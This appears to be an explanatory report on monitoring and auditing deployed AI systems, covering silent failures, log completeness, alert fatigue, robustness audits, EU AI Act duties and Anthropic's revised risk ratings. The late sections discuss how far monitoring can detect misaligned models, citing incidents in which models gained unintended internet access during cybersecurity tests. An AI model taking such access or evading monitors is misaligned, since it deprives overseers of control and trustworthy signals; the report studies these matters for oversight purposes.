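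The amount of missing data is a poor guide to how wrong a metric will be. *Robustness Evaluation of GPU Cloud Pricing Benchmarks under Incomplete Observations* (2026) tested several ways of deleting about 20% of the records behind a price index. When whole sources disappeared for a week at a time, the index published fewer values, but they were exactly right. Deletions that targeted low prices left more published values, with an average error of about 8%. Similarly, a log that records nothing for a few hours may distort the failure rate less than one that steadily loses a small, unrepresentative group of requests.

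### What combinations of changes suggest

A change in one indicator has many possible explanations, and a second indicator can rule some of them out.

| What the charts show | Likely explanations | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer recorded faults, falling completeness | The log is losing failures, or the component that reports faults has crashed | Compare logged successes with the bill, and send requests designed to fail |
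| Fewer recorded faults, steady completeness | A real improvement, easier requests, or a detector that has stopped working | Trigger each detector on purpose, then look at the marked changes |
| More recorded faults, with a new detector or rising completeness | Better detection, or a real decline at the same time | Run the new detector on stored requests from before the change |
| Stable components, a worsening whole | Loss at a connection between parts, or harder questions | Run the 500 test tasks both ways, then read full traces |
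| Worsening components, a stable whole | Retries and fallbacks are hiding the faults | Look at attempts per request and at spare capacity |
| More faults reaching a fallback, more complaints | The fallback gives poor answers | Have specialists grade a sample of its answers |
| Coverage, quality and completeness all fall together | A shared cause, such as an overloaded server | Compare the times of the gaps with the times of the faults |
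| Every indicator steady, more complaints | A fault that nothing measures, or a broken grader | Trace the complaints, and regrade answers that people have already judged |

Naveed and colleagues warn against monitoring only the model, because a system often gets worse while its components remain stable. A fault can start before the model, inside it or in the application that uses its output, and then spread through parts that are working normally. They give the example of a recommendation model whose accuracy in offline tests stays the same while users become less satisfied.

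Summary data can reveal such a problem but rarely locate it. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) gave five language models different views of the records from failed agent runs. When the models saw only the structure of the records, not their content, they detected most failures, scoring between 82.7% and 100% on a measure that combines missed failures and false alarms. However, they never identified the step where the failure began. With full records, four of the five models located that step well. The researchers had planted the failures, so real ones may be harder to trace, but the result supports going straight to the full records once a chart shows something is wrong.

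An average can also stay stable while the system's behavior changes. Bajaj describes a case from Pandey (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild*. Accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five rounds of evaluation while the diversity of the outputs fell by a factor of 6.5. Pandey concludes that standard metrics entirely miss four of seven kinds of failure in AI agents and detect the other three late. For the insurer, a sudden increase in identical answers to different questions would be worth investigating even if the graded sample seemed fine.

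### Failures of the measurements themselves

The last row of the table is the most troubling, because the charts show no reason to investigate. In August 2026 Bajaj named this problem "evaluation blindness". A measurement is blind to a failure if its values are the same as for a healthy system and no other signal reveals the difference. Bajaj distinguishes blindness that an operator could fix by adding a known type of monitor from blindness that no available signal could fix.

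To find out how common silent failures are, Bajaj collected 50 cases and sorted them into six classes. Thirty-six cases come from public sources such as court documents, regulatory filings, company postmortems, academic papers and news reports. The other 14 are synthetic composites that Bajaj built from anonymized patterns of failure at companies.

| Class | Example | Public cases | Composites | Public cases that were silent |
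|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model drift | A provider changes a model without notice | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| Infrastructure | Servers run out of memory | 4 | 3 | 0% |
| Integration | A search index holds old documents | 10 | 3 | 40% |
| Evaluation | Test questions leak into the training data | 5 | 0 | 100% |
| Safety and compliance | A legal brief cites invented cases | 13 | 0 | 62% |
| Operational | Nobody set an alert for a known problem | 0 | 6 | None to count |

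Of the 36 public cases, 19 (53%) were silent and were discovered only through an audit, a manual review or a complaint.

The composites are a serious weakness because they make up the whole operational class, leaving the study with no real evidence about how often failures in that class are silent. The abstract nevertheless calls the class 100% silent by definition, while the body applies that description to evaluation failures and lists operational ones as delayed. Bajaj excludes the composites from the 53% but argues that they don't distort the result, because including them gives 52%. That is weak support, since the same person wrote the composites and decided which were silent.

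The 53% figure also has problems. If evaluation failures are silent by definition, counting them as a finding is circular, and without them the share is 14 of 31, or 45%. Cases that reach a court or a newspaper are also unusually harmful, and the data can't include silent failures that nobody discovered. One source is the inquiry into the British Post Office's Horizon software, an accounting system from 1999 unrelated to language models.

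Bajaj labeled all the cases. Pandey, whose work the paper cites, independently classified 20 of them and chose the same class every time. This check didn't test whether they would agree that a failure was silent. The study is therefore useful as a list of things to monitor, and its public cases include silent failures in four of the six classes, but the insurer can't use it to estimate what share of its own failures are silent.

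In the personal-assistant system Wu describes, 67 automated checks ran on empty text for months and so tested nothing, yet a chart of passing checks would have looked excellent. The remedy was to break the system deliberately and confirm that each check detected the fault. The insurer could do the same for every detector after each major release.

### Alert fatigue, targets and better detection

People's reactions to the indicators can also change the figures. Staff who receive too many unhelpful alerts start to ignore them, a problem known as alert fatigue. Chen and colleagues found that 11.0% of generative AI incidents at Microsoft were false alarms, compared with 3.8% for other cloud services. Even a real incident may give engineers nothing to fix. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* reports that 75 of 156 severe incidents (48%) took up staff time but ended with no action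 or with monitoring only.

Control charts can make this worse. If a process is stable and its results follow a normal distribution, about 0.27% of points fall outside the limits by chance. An insurer that checks 50 charts every hour looks at 36,000 points a month and should expect about 97 false alarms, compared with about four if it checks once a day. Hourly checks are worthwhile only for problems that somebody would fix within the hour.

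Grouping alerts also helps. Bidollahkhani and colleagues limited every detection method to alerts in 1% of the periods they examined. One method's alerts formed 17 separate episodes and another's formed 10. An engineer who gets one message per episode would prefer the second, though the first gave earlier warnings on average. The insurer should record how many alerts led to action and how long staff took to respond. If it creates a fault record only when someone acknowledges an alert, alert fatigue will reduce the number of recorded faults, and the drop will look like an improvement.

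Targets cause a different distortion. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target. A team with a target for fewer fallbacks can lengthen the timeout, so customers wait longer for the same faulty model. A team with a target for log completeness can fill empty fields with "unknown". Either team could do this in good faith. The insurer can pair each target with a measure that would get worse if someone took the shortcut, such as waiting time for fallbacks and the share of valid values for completeness. People outside the team should also review a random sample of requests.

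Better detection, by contrast, makes a system look worse. *FailureAtlas* argues that silent failures are underrepresented in bug trackers, postmortems and reliability figures because most operators have no way to detect them. Suppose 20,000 of the assistant's answers are wrong every month, and the insurer replaces a grader that catches 40% of them with one that catches 80%. Recorded failures double from 8,000 to 16,000, even if neither grader raises false flags. To find out whether the answers also became worse, the insurer can run the new grader on stored answers from earlier months. A manager who sees only the doubling might cut the new grader's budget, so the insurer should announce the expected rise beforehand.

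Publicity can have the same effect on industry-wide incident counts. Attendees at the NIST workshops noted that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage, so a rise in reported incidents may partly reflect more interest from journalists.

### One combined score or separate indicators

Because charts can be misread in so many ways, managers may want a single score. A score is easy to follow, lets a company with 200 AI services see which ones need attention first, and can replace several alerts with one. Designing it also requires people to state how much each kind of failure matters.

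Bajaj's failure budget, for example, assigns three points to each critical failure, two to each high-severity failure, one to each medium-severity failure and half a point to each low-severity failure. It then compares the points per 1,000 requests with a limit for that type of service, such as one point for credit decisions and five for customer service. This has an advantage over a plain failure rate, which counts a wrong greeting the same as a wrongly refused loan.

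The paper's example also shows how a score can mislead. A credit assistant handles 100,000 requests and has one critical and one high-severity failure. Together these count for five points, or 0.05 per 1,000 requests, which is 5% of the limit. The paper's table lists 50% and a status of "warning", but under the paper's rules 5% is "healthy" and even 50% would be only "elevated". Somebody who saw only the status could not detect the mistake.

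A score can also hide changes that cancel out. Suppose the claims assistant has 5,000 faults a month and handles 4,000 of them, and the log then starts to lose 650 of the 1,000 failures:

| | All faults logged | 650 failures missing |
|---|---|---|
| Fault coverage, from the log | 80% | 92% |
| Success on the 500 test tasks | 86% | 86% |
| Completeness of fault records | 100% | 87% |
| Average of the three | 88.7% | 88.3% |

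The average barely changes, although the first and third rows together match the pattern of failure records going missing from the log. Different weights would give a different result, and there is no standard way to choose them.

Some combinations are easier to defend because they measure something definite. For example, coverage multiplied by completeness is the share of all faults that are recorded in the log as handled, which is 80% in both columns. Losing records of failures can't improve this figure. However, calculating it requires an independent count of faults, and it leaves out wrong answers that have no fault record.

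The insurer would do best to keep the three indicators separate for the engineers who choose the next check. For managers, it can report the error budget, which combines outages and wrong answers in a unit that is meaningful to customers, and show log completeness beside it. If managers want a single color for each service, that color should reflect the worst of the three indicators instead of their average, so that a good result on one can't hide a bad result on another.

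## Using the record to judge robustness

Individual indicators help engineers find faults, but a manager, customer or regulator will eventually ask the insurer whether its claims assistant is robust. To answer, someone has to compare the record with the robustness claim. Owotogbe and colleagues call this comparison robustness auditing and distinguish it from testing. A test shows how a system behaved under certain conditions, while an auditor also judges whether those conditions match the claim and whether the evidence is enough to support it.

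### From the record to a verdict

An assessor can work through five steps:

1. Check the scope, meaning the system, period and conditions that the claim covers.
2. Check that the record is complete enough.
3. Compare the results with the acceptance criterion, the result the system must reach for the claim to hold.
4. State the remaining uncertainty.
5. Accept the claim, restrict it, reassess it with more evidence, or withdraw it.

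The insurer claims that the assistant "answers at least 99% of valid requests correctly in every 30-day period, including when a model provider has an outage". The last part could mean that the monthly figure includes requests made during outages, or that the assistant must also reach 99% during the outages themselves. About 5,000 requests a month run into a fault at the main model provider, and the assistant handles about 78% of them properly. The other 1,090 or so use only 11% of the monthly error budget, so the claim could be true in the first sense, but it is clearly false in the second. The insurer should settle the meaning before anyone sees the results, or it will be tempted to choose the one that makes the claim true.

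One period can also cover two systems. Suppose the insurer switches models after 19 days of a 30-day period. 99.4% of the old model's answers were correct, compared with 98.5% of the new model's. With even traffic, the average is 99.07%, which meets the objective even though the system customers now use falls short of it. The assessor should give a separate verdict on each version.

The criterion determines how complete the record must be. If the assessor knows nothing about the missing requests, the claim is safe only when the known failures and the missing requests add up to no more than the error budget. In the month when the insurer logged 4,850 failures, the budget of 10,000 left room for 5,150 missing requests. The log therefore needed to hold about 99.5% of all requests, but it held 97%.

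The assessor can then compare the range of possible failure rates with the 1% limit:

| Possible failure rate | Verdict |
|---|---|
| 0.6% to 0.8% | Accept |
| 0.585% to 1.585% | Reassess with more evidence |
| 1.2% to 1.5% | Withdraw |
| 0.6% to 0.8% for status questions, 1.2% to 1.5% for coverage questions | Restrict to status questions |

The second row is the month in which the insurer had two incomplete logs. The insurer shouldn't count that month as a pass just because nobody has shown that the assistant missed its objective. The insurer made the claim, so it should be able to support it with evidence, and it shouldn't repeat the claim to customers until it has that evidence.

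It is reasonable to restrict a claim to conditions that people can recognize in advance, such as the type of question. Restricting it to logged requests would be a poor choice, since a customer can't tell whether the log is working. A restriction chosen after seeing the results can also be misleading, because an assessor who looks at 20 groups of requests will probably find a few that pass by luck. The insurer should therefore check the restricted claim on the next month's data.

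The assessor should list the sources of uncertainty separately because they need different remedies. Reviewing more answers narrows a statistical range, but only better logging reduces the number of missing records. Regrading a sample can reveal a biased grader, and tests can cover conditions that haven't occurred. A short written verdict might be:

> From March 1 to March 30, with model version A and prompt version 12, between 0.6% and 0.8% of valid requests failed. This range allows for missing records and includes requests made during outages. It supports the claim that at most 1% of valid requests fail over the whole period. The verdict does not cover storms, because traffic never exceeded 1.4 times its normal level. It expires on September 30, or earlier if the model changes.

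### When a review finds no failures

A limit of 1% is far too loose for some failures. Suppose the insurer also says that the assistant reveals one customer's claim to another customer in at most 1 in 10,000 requests. That would still allow 100 disclosures a month. The insurer wants none, but it can't prove that there were none by checking a sample.

The log holds 970,000 of the month's 1,000,000 requests. Software checks a random 100,000 of these for other customers' details and finds no disclosures. If the true rate among logged requests is p, the chance of finding none in n requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

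(1 − p)¹⁰⁰,⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ 100,000 = 0.003%

The 3 is −ln 0.05, or 2.996, rounded. At this limit, the 970,000 logged requests would include about 29 disclosures, well under the 100 that the claim allows.

But 30,000 requests left no record. If all of them disclosed something, the total would be 30,029, or about 3% of requests, which is 1,000 times the limit calculated from the sample. That is unlikely, but the claim could fail if only 72 of them did, or about 1 in 400. This is harder to rule out, because a fault that mixes up customers' sessions might also prevent the log from recording those sessions properly.

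Recovering missing records would help much more than checking more of the logged requests. If the insurer checked all 970,000 logged requests and found no disclosures, the worst case would fall only from 3.003% to 3.000%. The gateway log covers 20,000 of the 30,000 missing requests, and if it has enough detail to rule out disclosures in those, the worst case falls to about 1%. To support the claim without any assumption about missing requests, the insurer would need a log that is about 99.993% complete.

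Evidence from the policy database may be easier to get. If the database keeps its own complete access log, the insurer can check whether every lookup was for a claim belonging to the logged-in customer, even for requests missing from the application log. This check would not catch a disclosure from a cached answer, because the assistant can send a cached answer without querying the database.

The limit of 3 in 100,000 also assumes that the software detects every disclosure. If it detects only 80%, the limit rises to 3 ÷ 80,000, or 3.75 in 100,000. If the insurer had instead checked 20,000 whole conversations of five requests each, and a mix-up affects every request in a conversation, the sample would amount to only 20,000 independent trials. The limit would then be 0.015%, too high to support the claim. Picking single requests from many conversations gives a tighter limit for the same amount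 of checking.

### When to reopen a verdict

A verdict describes a system at a certain time. Owotogbe and colleagues recommend a new assessment at planned intervals and after important changes, including model updates, robustness failures and newly discovered methods of attack. Some practitioners they surveyed warned against reassessing after every minor change. The insurer can avoid arguing about each case by listing its triggers in advance:

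| Trigger | What to reassess first |
|---|---|
| A new model, prompt or document index | The 500 test tasks, then the first weeks of live results |
| A new supplier, or a major change at an existing one | Shared causes of failure and the quality of the fallback |
| A new use, such as questions about business insurance | The scope, since the old verdict doesn't cover it |
| A logging gap during the period assessed | The worst-case failure rate |
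| A grader that turns out to be wrong | The graded answers from that period |
| A serious failure, or complaints that no indicator explains | The claim it contradicts and the monitors that missed it |
| The expiry date | Whether the system and its use still match the verdict |

Discovering a logging gap or a faulty grader can change a verdict about a system's past robustness, even if the system hasn't changed. The insurer should then publish a correction and keep the original, so that readers can see what changed and why. METR (2026), the independent evaluator, did this with its review of Anthropic's argument that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. It published the original and updated reviews together, and both include an appendix on the differences.

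### The 44 requirements for robustness audits

Owotogbe and colleagues have made the broadest attempt so far to set out what a robustness audit needs. They screened 2,890 records, kept 74 papers and derived 43 requirements from them. They then asked 128 practitioners to rate each requirement, and 81.2% of the 5,504 ratings were "agree" or "strongly agree". The practitioners' comments led to a 44th requirement, on outside dependencies.

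| Subject | What an audit should examine | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The claim, the system's boundary, the conditions and any justified exclusions | 81% |
| Reassessment | Whether an earlier conclusion still holds after a change | 84% |
| Monitoring | What the operator monitors, how often, and which changes trigger an investigation | 81% |
| Logging | Whether logs hold the inputs, outputs, versions, settings, alerts and failures needed to investigate a problem | 84% |
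| Outside dependencies | Which outside services matter, how their failure or change would affect the system, and what the auditor couldn't inspect | Not rated |

The logging requirement also covers how long the operator keeps the logs and how it protects them from alteration, but it doesn't include an independent count of the events that should be in them. An auditor could find every listed field in the insurer's log and still miss the 30,000 requests that left no record. The insurer should add a completeness figure to its own checklist.

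The requirement on outside dependencies came from two practitioners' comments after the survey, so nobody rated it. It matters a lot to the insurer, because the insurer can inject an outage of the hosted model but can't inspect the provider's servers. In its verdict, the insurer should name the model version that the provider reported and acknowledge that the server software may have changed without notice.

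The high level of agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Few people who work on AI would disagree that an audit should log evidence or check data quality, and even the least popular requirement got 72% agreement. The 1,720 invitations produced 143 responses. Of the 128 people included, 57% were aged 18 to 24, and about four in five had three years or less of experience in assessing robustness. Only 29 had monitored robustness after deployment. The literature search also required terms such as "practitioner" and "interview", so it probably missed some technical studies.

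Nobody has tested whether the requirements improve real audits. Owotogbe and colleagues suggest having several auditors assess the same system using the requirements and comparing their evidence and conclusions with those of auditors who work without them. Operators can use the list to find gaps in an audit plan, but until someone runs this comparison, meeting all 44 requirements isn't evidence that a system is robust.

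### What the EU AI Act requires

Some operators will have to keep this kind of record by law. The EU's AI Act puts its main duties on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A company that develops a system and markets it or puts it into use under its own name is a provider, and one that uses a system in its work is a deployer. One company can be both. As adopted in 2024, the Act requires the following:

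| Article | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can automatically record events throughout its lifetime, including events that help identify risks and substantial modifications |
| 15 | Provider | Achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and make the system as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise |
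| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, monitor the system, suspend its use and notify others if it may present a risk, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyze data on the system's performance after sale, following a written plan |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them, or within 10 days after a death and two days for some of the most serious cases |

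Owotogbe and colleagues note that fines for breaching provider duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026. According to the National Law Review (2026), the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery, the new date is August 2, 2028. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a guide to the amendment, notes that it rolled back nothing already in force. Companies that need the exact wording of each duty can use Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks every addition and deletion.

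An assistant that only answers questions about claims would probably not be high-risk, though the Act's high-risk list includes AI that assesses risks or sets prices for life and health insurance. If the logging duties applied to the insurer, deleting text after 90 days could breach them wherever that text was part of the required logs.

Article 12 requires only that a system be able to record events. The system on Anthropic's contractor platforms could record classifier results, but a setting had turned the recording off. The Act also sets no minimum for log completeness, so a provider has to choose one and justify it. The worst-case calculation is a good way to do this because it links the share of missing records to the failure rate the provider has promised.

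Technical standards may eventually give more detail. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, was still a draft in 2025, so operators should check its current status before relying on it. Even after publication, an international standard creates a legal presumption that a system complies with the Act only if the EU lists it in its Official Journal as a harmonized standard. A common format would make it easier to combine logs from several suppliers, but operators would still have to count the missing records themselves.

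### The resilience duty in a recruitment system

The requirement to be "as resilient as possible" is hard to turn into engineering work. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) break the main duties for high-risk systems into 94 checklist items and 488 guiding questions. They developed the questions with a bank's software and compliance teams. Their example system uses another company's language model to read résumés, score applicants and produce a shortlist. Human recruiters then make the final choice from the shortlist.

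Suppose 400 people apply for a job, and the main model goes down after scoring 250 of them. A backup model scores the other 150. Every applicant gets a score, so the usual measures show a successful fallback. But if the backup gives the same résumé six points less on average, the last 150 applicants have a worse chance of reaching the shortlist because of an outage. Several of the guiding questions, shortened here, would help the provider find this problem:

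| Question | What useful evidence would include |
|---|---|
| Which faults in other companies' systems could affect yours, and have you tested them? | Results from injected outages, slow replies and model changes |
| How do you detect these faults during use? | Alerts for failed calls, and regular rescoring of a fixed set of résumés |
| What do you do after detecting one? | A rule that delays the shortlist until one model has scored everyone |
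| Can the backup handle peak load? | A load test at the volume expected on the application deadline |
| Do the logs show what each outside model contributed? | The model's name and version beside every score |

The question about peak load would also have helped Sentry, whose backup regions ran out of capacity when traffic moved to them. The question about logs matters after an incident, because without the model's name in the logs, the employer couldn't find the 150 applicants it needs to rescore.

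Two other useful questions are how much time passed between the first sign of a risk and the decision to suspend the system, and whether anyone audits the logging system for completeness. A provider can answer both with records, which makes them more useful than asking whether a system is "robust".

The questions don't set pass marks. For example, providers must state what numerical threshold corresponds to an appropriate level of robustness and justify their answer. That flexibility is sensible for a general tool, but two providers could give equally thorough answers and hold their systems to very different standards. Punzi and colleagues haven't yet evaluated the questions with users, so we don't know whether teams that work through all 488 build more resilient systems or mainly produce more documentation.

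The provider of the recruitment system may also be unable to get some of the evidence. It is responsible for the system's compliance, but the company that supplies the language model has to give it only fairly general information about how the model works and was developed. More detailed documentation goes to the authorities. Punzi and colleagues point out that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary and largely leaves this gap in place. They suggest filling it through contracts. A recruitment company could ask for advance notice of model changes, prompt reports of faults, and access to the logs for its own requests. A small customer may have little power to get these terms. If it can't get them, it should limit its robustness claim to what it can check from outside.

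### How Anthropic revised its risk ratings

Anthropic's risk reports are a public example of a company reassessing its own conclusions. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, set out its argument about sabotage by AI models as a series of numbered claims. This makes reassessment easier because a reader can see which claim a new finding affects, though it doesn't help with anything the report leaves out.

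In August, Anthropic disclosed that its biological-weapons classifiers had not run on its contractor platforms for eleven months. The Next Web reports that the company has raised its rating of the risk its models posed in February from "very low" to "low". The February report did not include the contractor platforms as a source of risk, so stronger evidence about Anthropic's other services could not have corrected the error. The record was also incomplete, because the setting that turned off the classifiers had turned off their logging too.

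When Anthropic later reviewed the conversations, it found no clearly concerning misuse. This is good evidence that the gap did little harm, but it doesn't show that the platforms were well protected. Many of the vendors that hired the contractors had weak screening, which raised the risk of misuse whether or not any occurred. Revising the February rating was therefore reasonable.

The discovery also made Anthropic think it more likely that it has other gaps of this kind that it doesn't know about. This affects more than one rating, because any argument that relies on a safeguard assumes that the safeguard is running. Checking each safeguard directly would be more informative than lowering the stated confidence in all of them by the same amount.

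The August report changed a second rating for a different reason. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those that act against their developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low", citing incidents in cybersecurity tests. The company believed its arguments probably still supported "very low", but chose the higher rating because it had become less certain. An assessor can fairly revise a rating on these grounds, even without proof that the system is worse. However, a rating in words doesn't show how large the change was, so a numerical range, even a wide one, would be more informative.

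The report's internal review shows why independence matters. Anthropic gave a Claude model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented or omitted anything. In 24 minutes the model produced three criticisms, including that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them. This was better than no review, but Anthropic had built the reviewer and chosen the question, and the reviewer was judging claims about models like itself. thezvi notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in governing the company, could have requested an outside review but had not.

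thezvi also doubts Anthropic's argument that its monitoring would reveal seriously misbehaving models. The company noticed the unintended internet access in its cybersecurity tests only after events at OpenAI prompted a review of old records. This is a strong objection to relying on monitoring for a prompt warning. It is a weaker objection to keeping the records, since the later review depended on them.

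Outside reviewers can have more evidence than the public. For example, Anthropic gave METR non-public material for its review of the February report's section on automated research. Readers can't check conclusions that depend on such material, so reviewers should state in their published findings what they were allowed to see.

A verdict should also include the main reason for its rating, because that reason determines when to reassess the verdict. If the risk is low because monitoring works well, a more capable model might not change the verdict much. But if the risk is low because current models can't do enough harm, every large gain in capability is a reason to reassess.

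### Conditions that have not occurred yet

Even someone who accepts the whole procedure could object that operational records cover only conditions that have already occurred. The insurer wants to know how its system will handle next year's storm, a new model and faults that nobody has imagined. A long record can even create false confidence, because millions of ordinary requests provide little information about how the system will behave in extreme conditions.

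A simple calculation supports the objection. Suppose the assistant has worked well through three storms, with 20,000 requests in each. The record contains 60,000 storm requests, but if overload affects either a whole storm or none of it, the insurer has only three trials. The 95% upper limit on the chance of failure in the next storm is then 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or about 63%.

Owotogbe and colleagues would reply that robustness always depends on conditions, and that an audit should not extend its conclusion beyond the ones it assessed. This is correct, and a claim about normal traffic doesn't need evidence from storms. But policyholders need the assistant most after a storm, so a claim that excludes storms is honest but not very useful. The insurer can widen the claim by adding load tests and injected faults to the evidence, as long as the verdict states which parts rest on tests and which on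 live use.

Records are still valuable for rare conditions because they can refute a claim more easily than they can support it. Handling three storms well is only weak evidence of robustness, but one storm in which half the requests fail is enough to withdraw the claim. Records can also reveal a near miss. If database attempts per request rose from 1.1 to 2 at the height of the last storm, the assistant may have been close to collapse even though almost every customer got an answer. The insurer can also use records of how often each condition occurs to decide which tests to run first.

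Neither records nor planned tests cover faults that nobody has thought of. For those, the insurer has to rely on protections that work whatever the cause, such as a safe stop, a human fallback and a person with the authority to turn the assistant off at any hour. It can test all three without knowing what the next fault will be.
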